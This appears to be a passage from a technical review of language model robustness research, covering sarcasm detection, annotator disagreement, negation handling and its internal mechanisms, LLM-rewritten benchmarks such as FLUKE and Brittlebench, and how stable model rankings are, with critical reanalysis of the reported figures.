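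False alarms at this rate would be a serious problem where sarcasm is rarer than in a balanced test. If 50 of 1,000 comments were sarcastic, such a model would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 475, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. These tests use different models, texts and prompts, so they don't support a general claim that language models label too many texts as sarcastic, or too few.

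Having a model reason step by step before it answers has not reliably helped. In Chun and colleagues' test, the average score was 20.2 percent with this reasoning and 20.0 percent without it. In *Sarc7*, it improved the scores of two models and lowered those of three. Supplying relevant background looks more promising. *The Register Gap* cites work from 2025 in which retrieving context for the prompt raised F1 by 9.87 percent in the best case. Background may help more because a model can't reliably infer a fact it lacks. But context isn't always enough, since the models in Chun and colleagues' test did poorly even with a description of each situation.

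### When readers disagree

All these scores assume that each remark has one correct label. Researchers check this by measuring how often annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People agree fairly well on whether a remark is sarcastic, but much less on what the speaker feels. For a yes/no question with 50 percent chance agreement, two people who agree on 80 percent of the remarks have a κ of 0.6. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) cites values of 0.56 to 0.62 for sarcasm in English, so a model that copied one person's judgements perfectly would score only about 80 percent against another's on a typical English set. The paper reports a κ of 0.77 for its own Yoruba collection. For the speaker's emotion in Chun and colleagues' sarcastic scenes, κ was only 0.25.

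The label also depends on who supplies it. Some collections of online comments use tags that writers add to mark their own sarcasm. These tags record what the writer meant, but a reader who sees a comment without its tag may have no way to tell that it is sarcastic. Other collections use readers' judgements, which show only how a remark comes across.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that kept every annotator's answer. One of its collections has about 7,000 replies that both their writers and outside readers rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. When Steve says "hi!" and the other person replies "hi", four readers rated the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2. The irony collection includes a post about when a few small coins could buy a day's food, followed by the reply "How old are you?" Most annotators called the reply ironic, according to *DeMeVa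 at LeWiDi-2025* (2025). A model that labeled it sincere would lose a point, although the question could be sincere.

The competitors had to predict how each annotator would answer. On irony, a simple program that always gave the most common answer was wrong 31.6 percent of the time. The best system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time and was the only one to do significantly better than the simple program. On the sarcasm ratings, the best system was off by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the simple program.

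Including earlier ratings by the same annotator in that system's prompts improved its predictions a great deal, while including age and gender hardly helped. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences in how people judge sarcasm rather than from carelessness. Scoring against a single "correct" label hides these differences and marks a model wrong when it agrees with the minority.

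Keeping all the ratings doesn't show which minority answers are reasonable and which are mistakes. Another collection in the competition, VariErr NLI, addresses this for natural language inference. Four annotators explained their labels and later judged whether each label and explanation was valid. The sarcasm and irony collections contain no such explanations, so they don't show whether the reader who gave Steve's "hi" a 3 noticed a coldness that the others missed or pressed the wrong key.

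## Paired questions with and without negation

Researchers can isolate the effect of negation by asking a model two versions of a question, one with a negating word and one without. Negation suits this method because readers can all see whether a question contains the word "not", though they may disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic. Since nothing else differs between the two versions, a change in the answer should come from the negation. However, a model that chooses its words partly at random may also change its answer when asked the same question again.

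The negation can also be in a passage that accompanies the question, as in CondaQA, a 2022 benchmark. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), each CondaQA question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains a negated statement, and with three edited versions of that passage. One version paraphrases the original, one changes what the negation applies to, and one removes the negation.

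Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, summarise two influential papers. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. The models were insensitive to whether negation was present, didn't capture the meaning of negating words and failed to reason with them. Larger models did no better, or even did worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues. Fine-tuning helped but did not fully solve the problem.

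### How often models repeat their answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, applied the paired design to newer models. They took questions from six benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. A program then negated the questions with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What isn't the capital of India?" and three other variants.

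This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, checked whether each new question was grammatical, unambiguous and a negation of the whole original. The researchers discarded the 17 percent that failed, which left 105,048. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can add a meaning about time. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" could be about cities that have never been the capital.

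Yoon and colleagues use two main measures:

answer change rate = changed answers / originally correct answers

category preservation rate = changed answers of the right kind / changed answers

Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 original questions right and gives a different answer to the negated version of 300 of them. Its answer change rate is 60 percent. If 285 of the 300 new answers are the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question is about a capital, its category preservation rate is 95 percent. The table shows the results, in percent, for the half of the data that the researchers set aside for testing.

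| Model | Original accuracy | Answer change | Category preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

When asked the negated question, the models repeated between 37 and 71 percent of their correct answers, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" When they changed their answer, the new one was usually of the right kind. Larger models in the Gemma family repeated themselves less, which was not true of larger models in 2023.

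Small differences between models in this table mean little. Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their averages cover only the four text benchmarks. On those four, Gemma 3 27B averages 56.5 percent instead of 62.6 percent, Claude averages 54.8 percent, and GPT-5.6 Luna averages 42.4 percent. The averages also give every benchmark the same weight, although SynthWorlds supplies only 840 of the 105,048 pairs. Without SynthWorlds, Claude's answer change rate would be 65.3 percent.

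On average, the six open models repeated an original answer after negation more often when they were more confident in it, as measured by the probability they gave to its words. The strength and shape of this pattern vary by model. Models also tend to have a favourite answer to negated questions of a given type. If a model's favourite for capitals is "Paris", it has particular trouble with "What is not the capital of France?" In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the answer change rate was lower when the favourite was also the original answer.

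### What happens inside the model

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of the negating word through four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. In each layer of these models, attention heads carry information from earlier words to later positions, and MLP neurons process the result at each position. The model's answer forms at the last position of the prompt. To find which components matter, the researchers ran both versions of a question and replaced some internal values in one run with those from the other. If this shifted the model's preference between "Madrid" and "Paris", those values carried part of the effect.

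The effect of "not" reached the last position mostly through other words, including those that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". There it shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction for every question. Subtracting this common shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. Three changes follow in the later layers:

- Some heads put less weight on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
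- Other heads put more weight on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons favour a particular candidate, such as "Paris", and largely favour the same ones whatever the original answer was.

As a check, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had for the question without negation. This moved the model's preference 35.2 percent of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2.2 percent for randomly chosen components.

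The same changes occur when the model fails by repeating itself, but they are weaker. The weight that one head put on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent in successful cases, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent in failures. Strengthening the changes made the model abandon its repeated answer in 42 percent of failures, and nearly all of this effect came from the neurons.

The explanation for the role of confidence is less well supported. Yoon and colleagues suggest that suppression fails when the model's support for the original answer is too strong. However, when they measured how strongly the relevant attention paths supported the original answer, they did not find stronger support in failures than in successes in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B they found weaker support. The effect of the common shift also appears mostly in Gemma. Subtracting the shift at one chosen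 layer raised the share of original answers from 4.6 to 41.8 percent in Gemma 3 12B, but left it at about 20 percent in Llama and raised it only from 1 to 12 percent in Qwen. Subtracting it at other layers worked somewhat better in Llama and Qwen.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, also found that models suppress the negated concept and build a representation of its negation. It treats the second process as more central. According to Yoon and colleagues, the earlier study attributes failures to a separate shortcut in the late layers that overrides both processes, while they attribute failures to the weakness of the correction itself. Both explanations could be true.

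### Training models to change their answer

The training method that Yoon and colleagues propose, ALiT, exaggerates the effect that negation already has on the model. Before choosing a word, a model gives every candidate a score. For each candidate, the method computes a target:

target score = original score + β × (score after negation − original score)

When β = 1, the target is the model's current score after negation. The method raises β until another answer beats the original by the margin the original used to have.

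Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and they score 8 and 7 after negation. "Madrid" still wins, but its lead shrinks from 4 points to 1. Each unit of β shifts the lead 3 points towards "Paris", so turning the original 4-point lead into a 4-point deficit takes 8 points, or β ≈ 2.7. A more confident original answer needs a larger reversal. The model is then trained to match these targets on negated questions, while a penalty keeps its answers to ordinary questions the same.

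The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, one of the factual benchmarks, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give a specified alternative answer, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original. The table shows the results, in percent, on the five benchmarks they did not train on. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one, averaged over the kinds of answer.

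| Training | Answer change | Category preservation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

The DPO model almost never repeated itself, but nearly half of its new answers were of the wrong type. Supervised fine-tuning kept answers to the right type by repeating a few of them. On PopQA, its diversity was 8 percent, so a single answer made up about 92 percent of its responses to a typical group of questions. ALiT avoids both problems, and its average on four tests of general ability fell by less than half a point.

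A high answer change rate is therefore weak evidence that a model understands negation. A program that answered "Paris" to every question of the form "What is not the capital of ...?" would fail only on France, so it would score almost perfectly on both main measures. The five other benchmarks use the same four negating expressions as the training data, so these results don't show whether ALiT would help a model with a review that calls a film "not good".

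The paper's answer change rates for ALiT are inconsistent. When split by whether the original answer is also the favourite, the rates are 67.1 and 40.2 percent. No average of the two can reach the 85.0 percent in the main results, or the 96.6 percent on PopQA.

### An odd question

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" because almost anything would be a correct answer. Someone who received the question might well assume that "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". A model that gives the same answer with and without "not" may have ignored the negation or guessed what the user meant to ask. The answer change rate counts both as failures.

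Yoon and colleagues did not ask people to answer the questions, so there is no human rate for comparison. Their contrast between models and people rests on earlier psychological research. Three authors checked samples of the questions and of the automatic scoring, but their criteria covered grammar and meaning. The instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna told it not to reject a question for being unusual in ordinary conversation. The researchers also prepared but left out a variant called "incorrect_option", which apparently told the model to give a wrong answer. Results on that variant would have helped to distinguish misunderstanding from a reasonable guess about the user's intention.

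The paper doesn't state whether the models could reason before answering. This matters most for the two commercial models, since a model that first writes out what the question asks for might notice the "not". The figures of 48.0 and 60.3 percent may not apply to these models when they reason at length.

It is sensible to test negation only on questions that a model originally answered correctly. If a model answers that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and repeats "Barcelona" when the question is negated, its second answer is right by accident. But the restriction excludes 46 to 68 percent of the questions, depending on the model, and each model is tested on a different set. A model that answers more obscure questions correctly is also tested on the negated versions of those questions.

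The scoring of repetition seems reliable. On a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority of the three authors on 100 of 102 judgements about whether the model had repeated itself. Agreement about the kind of answer was lower, at 33 of 39. However, a model gets credit for changing its answer even if the new answer is wrong. For example, if a footballer later became a manager, the model gets credit for completing "His occupation is not" with "manager". Yoon and colleagues explicitly restricted only one benchmark, PhantomWiki, to questions with a single correct answer.

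### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues provide better evidence that the wording of a negated question matters. Their benchmark tests reasoning with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one item, the model reads "Savir must be at the party" and judges whether it is then probable that he will be there. This is probable, so the correct answer to "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" is "no". Taken literally, "Is it not correct that ...?" means the same thing, so its answer is also "no".

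Averaged over 29 models, accuracy was 52.3 percent when a prefix carried the negation ("incorrect" or "invalid") and 33.6 percent with the word "not" ("not correct" or "not valid"). The gap was much larger for some of the strongest models:

| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6 | 13.7 | 9.9 | 75.6 |
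| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 | 18.1 | 56.5 |

An accuracy of 17.5 percent is far below chance, which again suggests a misleading cue. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that he will be there?" often means "Surely he will be there?", and the speaker expects the answer "yes". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. If the questions are read this way, every correct answer flips, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score about 82 percent, slightly better than with the prefix.

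These results cannot show whether the models took the everyday reading or overlooked "not", because both lead to the same answers. The models didn't overlook every "not", since their accuracy averaged 56.5 percent on "Is it not probable that ...?" and 29.2 percent on "Does it not follow that ...?" Hasan and colleagues had no human participants either. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the figures are for immediate answers.

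Their benchmark accounts for a model's bias toward one answer better than the answer change rate does. They measure each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and on questions where "no" is correct, and report the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses scores 50 percent. The smallest Qwen 3 model had an overall accuracy of 54.8 percent but scored only 9.5 percent on this measure, because it nearly always answered "yes". Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50 percent. Only ten did so on the questions without negation, so negation is not the main cause of this bias.

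### Telling the model what "not" means

If ambiguity causes many of the errors, stating the intended meaning should help. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can apply a stated meaning of "not" to a set of rules. In logic and law, "not" can have several legitimate meanings. Consider two rules: the north door is open if the south door is not, and the south door is open if the north door is not. There are two consistent possibilities, each with one door open. Whether the north door is open depends on the meaning in force:

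| Meaning | When a statement counts as true | Is the north door open? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | It holds in at least one consistent possibility | yes |
| Skeptical | It holds in every consistent possibility | no |
| Well-founded | It has support outside a loop of negations; otherwise it may stay undefined | cannot be determined |
| Negation as failure | A proof succeeds; if the search for one fails, the statement is false | cannot be determined, because the search never ends |

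Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules and computed the correct answers with logic programs instead of relying on human judges. Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four meanings. The older o4-mini scored between 98 and 100 percent on three of them and 81 percent on the well-founded meaning, where it tended to answer "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three older open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31 and 74 percent. They also changed their answer on more than half of the items when only the order of the rules changed.

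Some of the open models' correct answers came from faulty reasoning. A loop of three negations leaves no consistent possibility, so the answer under the skeptical meaning is "yes", because the statement trivially holds in all of zero possibilities. Llama 3 8B answered 25 of 30 such questions correctly. On the same rules under the credulous meaning, where the answer is "no", it got 2 right. It apparently treated the loop as an ordinary chain of rules and answered "yes" under both meanings.

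When the prompt didn't specify a meaning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still agreed on all 120 items. They gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent possibility existed and all such possibilities led to the same answer. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't exactly match any of the four meanings, so a user who needs a particular one has to state it. The rules were artificial and all of similar size, so perfect scores on them don't guarantee perfect scores on a real rulebook.

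Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes here, yet it repeated about 40 percent of its answers in the test by Yoon and colleagues. It can evidently process "not" correctly. The prompts from Bao and colleagues stated what the word meant, offered "cannot be determined" as an option and let the model work through the rules in writing. Any of these may explain the difference.

Negation in ordinary instructions may be harder for weaker models. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation and every time when it used a compound negation.

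## Benchmarks rewritten by language models

The program behind the paired questions could only insert negation in a few fixed ways. A language model can make many more kinds of edit to almost any existing benchmark. Without a template, it can put a sentence into the passive, turn it into Singaporean English or swap its nouns for rarer ones. But it makes mistakes, so someone has to check that each rewrite still makes sense and work out its correct answer.

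### From a test item to a checked rewrite

Otmakhova and colleagues used 17 kinds of edit in FLUKE. Besides the typos, grammar changes and negation mentioned earlier, the edits include changes to capitalization, punctuation and word choice, and rewrites in a casual style or in Singlish, an English-based creole from Singapore. Some edits test for bias, for example by replacing names and objects with ones from regions that training data probably cover poorly.

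The researchers gave GPT-4o one item at a time, with instructions for one kind of edit. They discarded rewrites that altered more of the text than expected. Paid annotators then judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested edit and whether the result was fluent. The annotators accepted 93 percent of the rewrites in casual style, but only 50 percent of those involving words with prefixes or suffixes. In a second round, annotators labelled the accepted texts without seeing the original labels, and the researchers dropped texts whose label was unclear.

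This full check covered four classification tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, finding names in Wikipedia sentences and spotting contradictions in a dialogue. For school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following, the researchers used 13 of the edits and checked the new answers themselves.

In one mathematics problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity teams, so 24 − 4 − 3 = 17 students are not on a team. The rewrite says that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on a team, so the answer becomes 4 + 3 = 7. The researchers rejected a rewrite of another problem, about counting blue birds, because GPT-4o had replaced one "blue" with the invented word "sprat", which made it impossible to tell whether those birds were blue.

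Each kind of edit ended up with about 100 items per task. The annotation cost 7,233 euros, or roughly one euro for each finished classification item.

### Working out the score U

Otmakhova and colleagues compare each rewritten item with its original and compute

U = 100 × items whose correctness changed / all items

Suppose a model classifies ten film reviews before and after an edit:

| Before the edit | After the edit | Reviews | Counts towards U |
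|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 6 | no |
| right | wrong | 2 | yes |
| wrong | right | 1 | yes |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | no |

Three of the ten reviews count, so U is 30 percent. Accuracy falls only from 80 to 70 percent, because the repaired answer offsets one of the broken ones. Otmakhova and colleagues count repaired answers because a model that succeeds only with a particular wording still depends on that wording.

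If an edit changes the correct label, the model has to change its answer to stay correct. The program that answers "positive" to everything therefore does badly, with a U of 50 percent if negation reverses the label of five of the ten reviews. However, U doesn't depend on how many answers are right. A program that got every item wrong, before and after the edit, would have a perfect score of zero, so readers need to see accuracy as well. Unrelated mistakes also raise U, as described earlier.

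### Which edits changed the answers

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5 for the classification tasks and prompted five other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The table gives U in percent, averaged over all eight models for the first four tasks and over the five prompted models for the last two.

| Edit | Sentiment | Pronouns | Dialogue | Names | Mathematics | Instructions |
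|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capital letters | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Replaced words | 4.1 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Passive voice | 6.8 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Singlish | 6.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Names and objects from other regions | 6.0 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Negation | 19.1 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

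Negation has the highest U on four of the six tasks. It matters little for finding names, because adding "not" to a sentence doesn't usually change which words are names.

The passive voice has its largest effect when models must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The sniper shot the terrorist because he was a bad guy", "he" refers to the terrorist. Making the first clause passive reverses the order of the two people without changing the answer, so a model that relies on word order may switch its answer. The average is 26.2 percent, but old and new models differ widely, from 41.1 for T5 to 9.5 for GPT-5. New models show no such improvement on negation, with a U on pronouns of 24.5 percent for T5, 22.4 for GPT-5 and 30.6 for DeepSeek R1. Doubtful labels may explain some of this, since annotators agreed less about the negated sentences than about those in which two people had swapped roles.

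A high U can reflect improvements as well as declines. Most of the changes behind the 25.8 percent for names were improvements, because the models identified the unfamiliar names more easily than the original ones. Capital letters matter on this task because models use them to recognize names, and they matter for instructions because models sometimes confused a rule about capital letters with the capital letters in the instruction itself.

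Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent edits do more harm than corrupted text, but the averages they cite leave some tasks out of some rows. For example, their average for the passive voice is 6.1 percent because it omits the result for pronouns. Averaging each full row of the table above gives about 20 percent for negation, 10 for the passive voice and 4 for spelling, which supports their conclusion. But replaced words and capital letters both average 6 percent, so fluent edits don't always do more harm.

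### Why reasoning models did better on some tasks

The next table shows U for the five prompted models, averaged over all the edits. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, are on the right.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Sentiment | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Pronouns | 12.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
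| Instructions | 10.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Dialogue | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Names | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |

Otmakhova and colleagues don't explain the pattern. The reasoning models' advantage on mathematics is plausible because a model that writes out the steps has to use the altered condition in one of them. Negation produced a U of 7 and 9 percent for the two reasoning models, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the others. Finding names in a sentence involves no comparable chain of steps, so reasoning has less to improve.

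That doesn't explain why the reasoning models did worse on names. One likely cause is that they ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, while the other three ran at the most predictable setting. DeepSeek R1's U on names was at least 8.2 percent for every kind of edit, including some that hardly affected the other large models. Random variation would produce this pattern, and the scoring of names adds to it because it gives partial credit, so even one missed name counts. The figures are therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself makes a model less robust.

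The researchers also told GPT-5 which edit they had made, for instance that a text had been changed from the active to the passive voice. This brought no consistent improvement. On instructions, U rose by 1.5 points on average, apparently because GPT-5 sometimes mistook the notice for part of the task.

### New words or new sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rewrite that are supposed to keep the meaning. The study tested 23 models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), SQuAD (questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage) and AMEGA (open questions about medical cases). The models include GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from several families, all of which now have successors.

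Llama 3.3 70B produced both the lexical and the syntactic rewrites. For the lexical version, it replaced words with synonyms throughout an item, with instructions to keep technical terms. For the syntactic version, a grammar program first identified the parts of each sentence and the possible transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Llama then carried out the chosen transformation, keeping the original words where possible.

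| Benchmark | Measure | Average loss, new words | Average loss, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | accuracy in percent | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | word overlap with the correct answer, in percent | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues infer that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. However, their own example suggests that much of the loss on MMLU could instead come from replacing technical terms with synonyms. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The lexical version changes this to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes "Expectancy-value", another technical term, to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knows Maslow could probably still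 answer, but many MMLU questions test whether someone knows a term, and replacing it can make such a question unfair or impossible.

The syntactic version of this question left all four options unchanged, so the two rewrites differ in how much they alter as well as in what they alter. On SQuAD, where Llama had to leave the answer phrase in the passage untouched, new words lowered scores only about a quarter more than new structure did. On MMLU, new words lowered scores nearly five times as much as new structure. The paper describes no human check of the rewrites, so it is unclear how many of the points lost on MMLU were due to the models rather than to faulty rewrites.

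### Typos, padding and combined edits

Brittlebench also includes perturbations that are not paraphrases. Some corrupt words with typos, merged words or extra spaces. Others put spaces, blank lines or quotation marks around the prompt, or add material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. The rest are paraphrases by GPT-4o. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, and open Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

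The reported losses in average performance reach about 21 percent. That figure matches the drop for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt had extra quotation marks at both ends. Its accuracy fell 21.6 points, from 43.5 to 21.9 percent, or by about half. The same edit lowered Claude's accuracy by 1.9 points and GPT-5's by 0.8. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen 8B's accuracy by as much as 27 points. Combining two edits lowered Qwen 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45 points, and the order of the edits affected the result.

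Spaces around punctuation lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 for Claude, and every edit outside the padding group lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. Because these losses depend so little on the edit, they may come partly from some difference between the runs. If so, GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points on paraphrases overstates its sensitivity to wording.

Some failures in programming tasks came from copying errors in the prompt rather than from misunderstanding it. When a space split a word in the prompt, as in "numbe r", models sometimes copied the split into their program, which then didn't run. On multiple-choice questions, step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly, reducing Claude's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points with three of the most harmful word-level edits.

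The share of the variance that comes from rewording was at least a quarter for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less stable. Suppose model A always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right in half of their versions. Model B always gets 90 right and is equally unstable on the other 10. The variation within questions is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for both. The shares are

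A: 0.025 / (0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 20 percent

B: 0.025 / (0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 53 percent

B has the higher share only because it has no hopeless questions. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where rewording accounts for more than half of the variance. They suggest that many models have reached similar levels of knowledge on these benchmarks, so sensitivity to wording explains more of the remaining variance.

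### Do larger models cope better?

Otmakhova and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on rewritten school mathematics problems. The average U was 10.8 percent at 8 billion parameters, 4.2 percent at 70 billion and 5.5 percent at 405 billion. In the same order, U was 10, 2 and 2 percent for spelling, and 22, 17 and 18 percent for negation. With about 100 problems per test, the margin of error for negation runs from 15 to 31 percent for the smallest model and from 12 to 27 percent for the largest. The data don't show whether size helped with negation, but any benefit was clearly smaller than one would hope for from a fiftyfold increase.

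Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when Llama replaced words. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the drop in accuracy was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Larger models tended to lose less on SQuAD and AMEGA, where the correlations were −0.47 and −0.67.

The MMLU result is probably because small models start closer to the accuracy they would get by guessing. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent, and a bad rewrite doesn't lower that score. The last column of the table therefore divides each model's loss by the amount by which its original accuracy exceeded 25 percent.

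| Model | Original accuracy | Loss in points | Loss as share of accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

Measured this way, the larger model in each family lost a slightly smaller share of its original accuracy. All the models lost roughly the same share, as they would have if faulty synonyms had made a fixed share of the questions unanswerable. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore poor evidence that larger models are more fragile.

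In Brittlebench, the average loss over the four groups of edits was 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 for the 70B version. For Qwen, it was 4.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 32 billion. Larger models generally seem to handle typos and odd formatting better, but not every increase in size helps.

### Do rankings change?

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so a loss that affects every model equally may matter less to them than a change in the order. Kostić and colleagues measure the order with Kendall's τ:

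τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

For new words, τ was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. For new sentence structures, it was 0.99, 0.87 and 0.87, respectively. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that only two or three pairs changed places, and 0.87 means about 16. The model ranking on MMLU barely changed, although scores fell most on that benchmark.

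Many of the reversals on SQuAD involve models that were practically tied. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, fell from 8th to 12th place after the words were changed. But on the similarity measure that matches these ranks, the models originally in 8th to 12th place were within 0.4 points of one another on a test of 1,000 questions. Such small gaps did not firmly establish the original order, so it is hard to call the ranking brittle because that order changed.

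Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the ranking of their six open models in 63 percent of cases. This counts any change, including a swap between two neighbours, so the MMLU ranking with a τ of 0.98 would also count as changed. Their rank correlations are more informative because they measure how much the ranking changed. With six models, a swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and one model falling three places gives 0.66. Without solved examples in the prompt, spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, while padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67. Padding can therefore reorder these models substantially, while the mildest edits mostly swap close neighbours.

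### When the rewriting model also takes the test

GPT-4o wrote the items in FLUKE and was then one of the models tested on them. Llama 3.3 70B had both roles in the study by Kostić and colleagues. A model might perform better on its own phrasing than on phrasing from another source, which would make it look more robust than the other models tested.

Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o was more robust to the kinds of edit it wrote well. They judged how well it wrote each kind by how many of its rewrites the annotators accepted, and found no significant relation. For example, GPT-4o wrote fluent Singlish, but its answers were unstable when a text was in Singlish. This shows that writing an edit and handling one are different skills. Testing whether GPT-4o would have done worse on the same edits by another writer would require a second set of rewrites.

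The scores don't show a large advantage for models tested on their own rewrites. GPT-4o had the highest U of the five prompted models on pronouns and ranked in the middle on instructions. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on its own rewrites of MMLU, while Mistral Large lost 9.4 and Gemma 3 27B lost 9.5.

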